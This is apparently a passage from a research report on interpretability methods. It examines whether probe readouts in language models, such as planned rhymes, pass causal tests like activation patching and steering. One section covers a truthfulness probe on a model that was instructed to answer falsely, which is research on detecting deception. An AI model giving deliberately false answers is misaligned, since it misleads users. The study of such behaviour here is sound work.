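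Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, ran the same search on individual attention heads. In layer 8, every head scored 0% by itself. The two most important heads together scored below 20%, but a direction in the residual stream after that layer produced the intended output in about 70% of cases. Testing heads one at a time would have missed the signal, as it did for the heads that copy the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B. Patching groups of heads, or the residual stream they all write to, avoids this problem.

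Compensation is harder to catch because a backup source does nothing until the main source is removed. Suppose the score is a + c, and a later part of the network computes c = 1 − a. Normally a is 1 and c is 0. Setting a to 0 raises c to 1, so the score stays at 1. Removing c from a normal run also changes nothing, because c is already 0. A researcher can see the effect of a only by setting it to 0 while holding c at its original value of 0, which makes the score fall to 0.

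Real networks can compensate for a disabled component. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports backup heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the name when the heads that usually do so are knocked out. Makelov and colleagues cite similar behaviour in larger models as a known source of false negatives in patching. Freezing later components, as in path patching, separates a component's own contribution from the compensation that follows when it is disabled.

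### A direction that misses part of the cause

A probe's direction may overlap only slightly with the one that later layers use. If the two have a cosine similarity of 0.1, adding a vector of length 10 along the probe's direction moves the activation by only 1 along the direction those layers use. Khorasani and colleagues give this risk as a reason not to use probes for interventions at all.

Even a well-chosen direction may affect only some of the components that use the information. In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues computed the direction that most affected three heads known to copy the name. Patching along it changed 45.1% of the answers. A direction found with DAS at the same place changed 74.8%, although the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78. They suspect that the DAS direction did better because it could influence all later heads, not just those three.

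One useful control is to patch the whole activation at the same place. If that redirects the output but steering along the probe's direction doesn't, the content the model uses probably lies partly outside that direction. Another control is to steer where success should be easy. Han and colleagues' steering during the reasoning failed this check.

### Damage that looks like control

Jacopin's whole-activation patch also shows how a false positive can arise. It greatly lowered the natural word's score, so a researcher who measured only that drop would have concluded that the activation was important for the rhyme. But a patch can lower the score just by disrupting the model.

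A target rate guards against this, but poorly when there are few possible outputs, as shown by Cox and colleagues' results with random orthogonal directions on yes/no questions.

The control should disrupt the network about as much as the intervention does. Matching the intervention's length doesn't ensure this, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random vector of the same length may push the network into a state it never reaches. An activation from an unrelated input avoids this problem because the network produced it. Using both controls gives a better estimate of how many target outputs come from damage alone.

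### Pushing the output word directly

Some interventions produce the target reliably because they act on the output itself. By default, Khorasani and colleagues' Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI) adds αd, a multiple of d, to the last layer's activation. This increases the target's lead by α‖d‖², whatever the model had represented earlier. So HDMI could make a model write "appear" even if that model improvised all its rhymes.

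This is useful for controlling a model, but it can't show that the model used a plan. Any steering vector has the same problem if it points partly towards the target word's output vector and stays active until the model writes that word.

Researchers can measure how much of the effect is direct by holding later layers' contributions fixed, as Hanna and Ameisen did for their article features. Stopping the intervention several tokens before the target is due also helps, as does adding the same vector at other positions, which Lindsey and colleagues did with "green".

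### Activating a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues describe a less obvious false positive, in which a patch creates a route to the output that the network doesn't normally use. They illustrate it with a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

A probe could read x perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit alone would not affect the output. The second unit could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

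Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had changed the signal. But the third unit, which carries the signal, still holds 1. The patch picked up the difference between the two inputs from the unused first unit and used it to change the dormant second unit.

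Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Their target was the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for choosing the name. Its 3,072 hidden units feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on later layers. DAS still found a direction there that seemed to carry the signal. They measured success by how much of the score difference between the two names the patch removed:

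1 − (difference after) / (difference before)

Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average. The results, in per cent, were these:

| What they patched | Score difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
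| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that later layers can't read eliminated most of its effect. Patching the entire MLP activation also failed to produce the effect. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Every part of the residual stream can be read by some later component, so the first check there instead removed the part of the direction that the three name-copying heads ignore.

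They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the patch's effect didn't depend on anything the MLP had learned. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components, because those MLPs receive the signal and can write to the directions that later components read.

### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion", arguing mainly that directions everyone accepts as faithful also fail Makelov and colleagues' test. In the toy network, (0, 0, 1) is faithful because the third unit carries the input. Part of that direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, since 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. The remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with this shorter vector gives an output of only 1.8, which is 20% of the full direction's effect on the output.

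However, that figure depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the remainder defines, which means scaling the remainder to length one. The hidden state then becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), the output is 5, and the faithful direction passes. Scaling therefore makes the apparent illusion smaller, not larger as Wu and colleagues say. The illusory direction also passes the scaled test, because its remainder lies along the same line, so the toy network can't show that the test works.

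Wu and colleagues' broader point still holds. Activations naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of axes makes the illusory direction in the toy network look faithful. Their argument depends on treating real components, such as MLPs, as meaningful units. They accept that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out, but think this is unlikely to happen in every such layer.

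The criticisms of the experiments are more damaging. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that the score-difference measure can be large when behaviour hardly changes. If a model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure is already about 50%. But GPT-2 Small starts from a much stronger preference, about 33 to 1, so removing 47% of the score difference is a nontrivial change that leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with effects of this size would change the answer.

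Makelov and colleagues also ran a test on facts, in which a learned direction changed "Paris" to "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. But they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to produce the other fact's answer. Training on many pairs and testing on new ones, as Makelov and colleagues did for the name task, would detect this.

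An intervention on planned content is most likely to give the wrong verdict when a researcher trains a direction to produce the desired output. Most of the rhyme experiments instead replaced whole activations or used average differences in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream because later layers at that token must take their input from it.

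### Scoring the intervention itself

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) propose checking what an intervention did to the activation before interpreting its effect on the output. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy". An intervention should change the represented number of "boy" from singular to plural without changing that of "keys".

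To check both, they trained separate validation probes on different sentences from those used to design the interventions. They balanced these sentences so that neither noun's number predicted the other's. Completeness measures whether the intended property changed:

completeness = 1 − TV(probe's probabilities after, intended probabilities)

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the probe for "boy" gives plural a probability of 0.8 after the intervention, completeness is 0.8. For removal, the intended result is equal probabilities for singular and plural, and the distance is rescaled so that the score still runs from 0 to 1.

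Selectivity measures whether the other property stayed the same:

selectivity = 1 − TV(probabilities after, probabilities before) / largest possible TV

If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different quantity, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, here about 0.73. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero.

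Canby and colleagues compared six intervention methods and found that none was reliable in every layer. In all layers, methods that inserted the opposite value of a property were more complete and more reliable than methods that removed the property. The more reliable methods also changed BERT's behaviour more. Negative results from removal, including those from amnesic probing, are therefore weaker evidence that a model doesn't use a property than negative results from inserting new content. Nonlinear methods worked better in early and middle layers, and linear methods worked better in later layers, so intervening along a linear probe's direction may work poorly in the middle of a network.

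These scores still depend on what probes can decode. In the three-unit network, a validation probe might decode x from the first unit, which has no effect on the output. An intervention on that unit would then look complete, and the unchanged output would wrongly suggest that the network didn't use x.

Khorasani and colleagues applied the same scores to HDMI and to three methods that rely on a trained probe. These are the results on the subject-verb task:

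| Method | Llama-3 8B: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Pythia 70M: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep (linear) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| FGSM (gradient) | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD (gradient) | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

HDMI was the most reliable method on this test and on most of the paper's other grammar tests. But on one test with Llama-3, it scored 0.63 and FGSM scored 0.96. The paper's main contribution is showing that a researcher can change a represented property quite cleanly without training a probe to find the direction.

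An intervention can score high on reliability and still push the output word directly. HDMI makes the last activation resemble one that precedes a plural verb, so a validation probe will naturally classify that activation as plural. Neither score shows whether the model used the subject's number to choose the verb. Testing that would require intervening at an earlier layer, where the model still has to process the changed activation. HDMI also works at those layers.

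Khorasani and colleagues also describe a version that adjusts the current activation to make chosen words more likely several tokens later. It too works on the last layer, and later tokens don't attend to that layer's output, so the edit can affect them only through the next word the model writes. To test a rhyme stored at a line break, a researcher would have to apply the method in a lower layer, where later tokens can attend to the result.

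## What share of predictive readouts passes causal tests?

No survey or meta-analysis seems to have measured this share. One of the closest, *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), systematically reviews research on syntax in language models and pools accuracy scores from 147 studies that used probes. The scores were higher for parts of speech and agreement than for negation, but a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe decodes.

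*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) had five language models each rate up to 186 claims from interpretability papers. The models placed each claim and the method behind it on a ladder of causal evidence, with probing alone on the lowest rung. A claim counted as an overclaim if it ranked higher than its method. The overclaim rate ranged from 34% to 63%, depending on the rating model. This rate measures how researchers word their conclusions, so a paper can overclaim about a readout that the studied model does use.

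*Position* (2026) checks whether ten papers, two of them on probing, disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends using probes to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by steering or patching.

A few individual studies provide their own share. For example, Sharma and colleagues could decode three variables from their bracket networks and concluded that the networks used only one. But those variables describe brackets the networks had already read, not planned outputs.

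### A count from individual studies

The share for planned outputs has to be calculated from separate experiments. The table below does this for language models, and the count is this report's own. It includes only cases where a probe predicted an upcoming output better than some comparison and researchers intervened on the content that the probe had read. A readout passes if the intervention beat a control or, where the researchers ran none, if its success rate is too high for chance to be a plausible explanation. Each combination of model and target counts once, however many layers the researchers probed.

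More than half of the readouts come from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a workshop paper on experiments with yes/no answers.

| Study and target | Readouts tested | Probed position changed? | Control | Passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui, rhyme at the line break | 6 | Yes | Zero vector and unrelated sentence, but only at the last word | 1 |
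| Ma and Rui, rhyme at the last word | 3 | Yes | The same, in two of the three models | 3 |
| Cox and colleagues, answer before the reasoning | 20 | No, only later tokens | Random direction of equal length | 20 |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues, decision to call a tool | 4 | Yes, along with all other tokens | Unrelated true/false direction | 4 |
| Hanna and Ameisen, animal in a story | 3 | Yes | None reported | 0 |
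| Jung and colleagues, social event next in a story | 2 | Yes, along with many other tokens | Random direction | 1 |
| Han and colleagues, final answer during the reasoning | 1 | Yes | Steering where the answer is due | No verdict |

The six line-break readouts come from the models with a clear probe gap between the line break and the next token, and only Gemma-3-27B passes. In their text, Ma and Rui describe the gap as compatible with zero in Qwen3 models up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in the largest one, but they do not mention the 14-billion-parameter model. Patching the line break in that model gave a target rate of only 7%. If its probe gap is clear too, the share that passes falls from one in six to one in seven.

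The last-word row covers the largest model in each family, for which Ma and Rui show probe results at every position.

Cox and colleagues report that steering along the probe's direction was more effective than the control "in all cases", which gives 20 out of 20. In their abstract, they claim only that the flip rate was substantially higher in most combinations of model and task. Both statements can be true, but fewer than 20 would pass if a pass required a substantial difference. The row also excludes the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, which they could hardly steer on any of the four tasks.

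The steering experiment by Han and colleagues counts as neither a pass nor a fail because the steering method failed their own check. The probe also could not clearly read the final answer during the reasoning, so there was hardly a readout to test. Their swap of whole activations changed the next name in most cases, but it is not in the table because it concerns the word the model was about to write.

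The table also leaves out experiments that changed a rhyme or a noun without scoring a probe for it. These include most of the work by Maar and colleagues, by Jacopin, and by Lindsey and colleagues.

### How the share changes with the rule

The same rows give very different shares, depending on which tests qualify:

| Rule for including a test | Passing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every test in the table with a verdict | 29 of 38 | 76% |
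| The intervention included the probed token | 9 of 18 | 50% |
| The intervention changed activations only at the probed token | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| As above, leaving out the word that sets the rhyme | 1 of 9 | 11% |
| Only the probed token changed, with a control at that token | 2 of 2 | 100% |

The drop from 76% to 50% comes entirely from removing Cox and colleagues, who left the probed activation as it was.

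The 11% comes closest to answering the usual question of whether the model uses something it has prepared in advance. The three passes at the last word are weak evidence of planning, because a model needs the word it has to rhyme with whether or not it plans. But nine readouts are a very small sample. Even if the six line-break readouts were independent of each other, one pass out of six would be compatible with a true share from about 3% to 56%.

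We should be suspicious of the best result, in the last row, because its rule excludes the failed patches. The rule looks like the strictest because it requires a control at the same token. But researchers have little reason to run a control on a patch that almost never produces the target rhyme, since the patch fails with or without one. Ma and Rui ran their controls at the last word, where patching worked.

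The share also depends on whether we count models or layers, since each layer has its own readout. Ma and Rui's three largest models have 64, 62 and 80 layers, or 206 in total. Steering at the line break worked well in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B and did no better than noise in the other two models. That is one pass out of three if we count models, but counting layers would give at least 11 passes out of at most 206 readouts.

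Researchers can also disagree about what counts as beating a control. In the Sokoban experiments by Bush and colleagues, trained probes had a higher success rate than the average untrained probe in all six combinations of layer and route. But the untrained probes varied so much that only one of the six success rates was more than two standard deviations above that average. Requiring that margin would test whether a trained probe beats nearly every control rather than a typical one. It is too strict for such noisy controls, because two of the six combinations would have needed a success rate above 100% to pass.

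### Splitting one probe into features

A single readout can also be partly causal. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truthfulness probe into sparse features and removed different groups of them. They had instructed the model, Gemma 2 9B, to give wrong answers about factual statements. At the last token of the prompt, before the model answered "True" or "False", the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

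The probe targets a state connected with truthful or deceptive behaviour, not a word the model will write several tokens later. The study therefore doesn't belong in the count of planned outputs, but it shows what a pass for a whole probe can hide.

Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. It approximates the activation h as a sum of feature directions d_i, each multiplied by the feature's activation f_i. If w is the probe's weight vector, its score is roughly

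w · h ≈ Σ f_i (w · d_i)

They ranked the features once by the size of w · d_i, which measures how strongly the probe weights a feature, and once by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in f_i would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False".

The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. Random rankings would share about 0.02 and 2.4 on average, so the overlap is far greater than chance but still small.

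To test the features, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted f_i d_i from the activation for 16 features at a time and counted how many answers changed:

| Features removed | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by a learned mask | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Top 16 by probe weight | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| Top 16 by gradient | 5.4 | 0.055 |
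| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

Removing the features that the probe weighted most had a fairly weak effect, and removing those with the largest gradients did no better. A gradient only predicts the effect of a small change, and removing a feature completely can be a large change. Removing the features that ranked high in both lists changed about twice as many answers.

Tiwari and colleagues trained the learned mask to pick features that reproduce the probe's score, taking into account how active each feature is, but without using the model's answers. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, and removing the mask's 16 features changed nearly as many. So information from the probe was enough to find features that affect behaviour. The unreliable step was judging a feature by its weight alone, as Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge. Their title suggests a wider gap between decoding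 and use than these results support.

Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's top 16 features as a group, so the study doesn't show how many of them drive behaviour. The effects of groups also can't be added up. Removing the 96 highest-ranked shared features changed 31% of answers, but removing all 126 changed only 10%, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

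The abstract also reports a larger contrast than the most careful test found. In the abstract, removing shared features changes up to 27% of answers, and removing features ranked highly only by the probe changes 6%. The 27% comes from removing 54 features. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 28 features per group on half of the data and tested them on the other half, removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

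Two further details make the causal result harder to interpret. In one test, 90 of 800 answers changed, and 86 of those went from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues expected this shift because they had removed a signal for truth. But the model answers immediately after the changed activation, so the same shift would occur if some of the features simply favoured the word "True". They also compared removing the whole direction with removing 16 random features, when removing a random direction would have been a closer match.

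### Why the results do not add up to a percentage

Pooling the rows would wrongly treat the readouts as independent evidence. The 20 readouts from Cox and colleagues come from five models in two families, all tested on the same four tasks. Four of Ma and Rui's six line-break readouts come from one model family, and all six models were tested on the same five pairs of prompts.

Jacopin's results show how much this can matter. He gives a 95% interval of 62% to 78% for the share of his 136 tests on Gemma 2 2B in which the effect was largest at the last token. But these tests combine only four prompts with 34 replacement rhymes each. If results from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, and each prompt supplies m of the n tests, the tests are worth about

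n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the 136 tests are worth about 18, and the interval widens to roughly 49% to 91%. Nobody has estimated this correlation for the studies in the table.

The overall share also depends heavily on whether one large study is included. In Xun's steering experiment, only 5 of 48 readouts would pass. The table leaves out all 48, partly because the largest model could barely do the task early in training. Including them would lower the overall share from 76% to 40% (34 of 86).

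Publication bias probably distorts the count too. Null results from steering are hard to publish because they are ambiguous. Han and colleagues are unusual in describing several attempts that produced no usable statistics, and nobody knows how many similar attempts other teams have dropped. But the bias need not always favour passes, because a clear gap between decoding and use is also publishable. Ma and Rui's main result is such a gap.

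The choice of tasks makes researchers more likely to find planning. Rhymes and grammatical articles require a model to fit an early word to a later one. Hanna and Ameisen also chose tasks that models had probably met in training, because models tend to do better on those. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies did, so there was no readout to test at that distance. A share based on couplets therefore can't be applied to a model's other writing.

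In addition, 28 of the 38 readouts with a verdict come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The share that passes could be higher in larger models, although Ma and Rui's results at the line break suggest that size alone doesn't determine whether a readout passes.

The number of readouts available to test depends on the probe. Han and colleagues tried to predict a model's answers to MMLU questions from its activations at the end of the prompt. Their small probe was right 26.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing, although it could recover an artificial answer signal they had planted there. Boppana and colleagues used attention probes on much larger models and could read MMLU answers from the start of the reasoning. Those readouts would enter the count once someone tested them causally, but a team with a weaker probe might have found nothing to test.

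A pass rate also covers only what probes can find. In Huang and Chang's counting network, patching some tokens changed the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. The pass rate excludes such tokens, so even a reliable one would not measure how much of a model's planning the probes miss.
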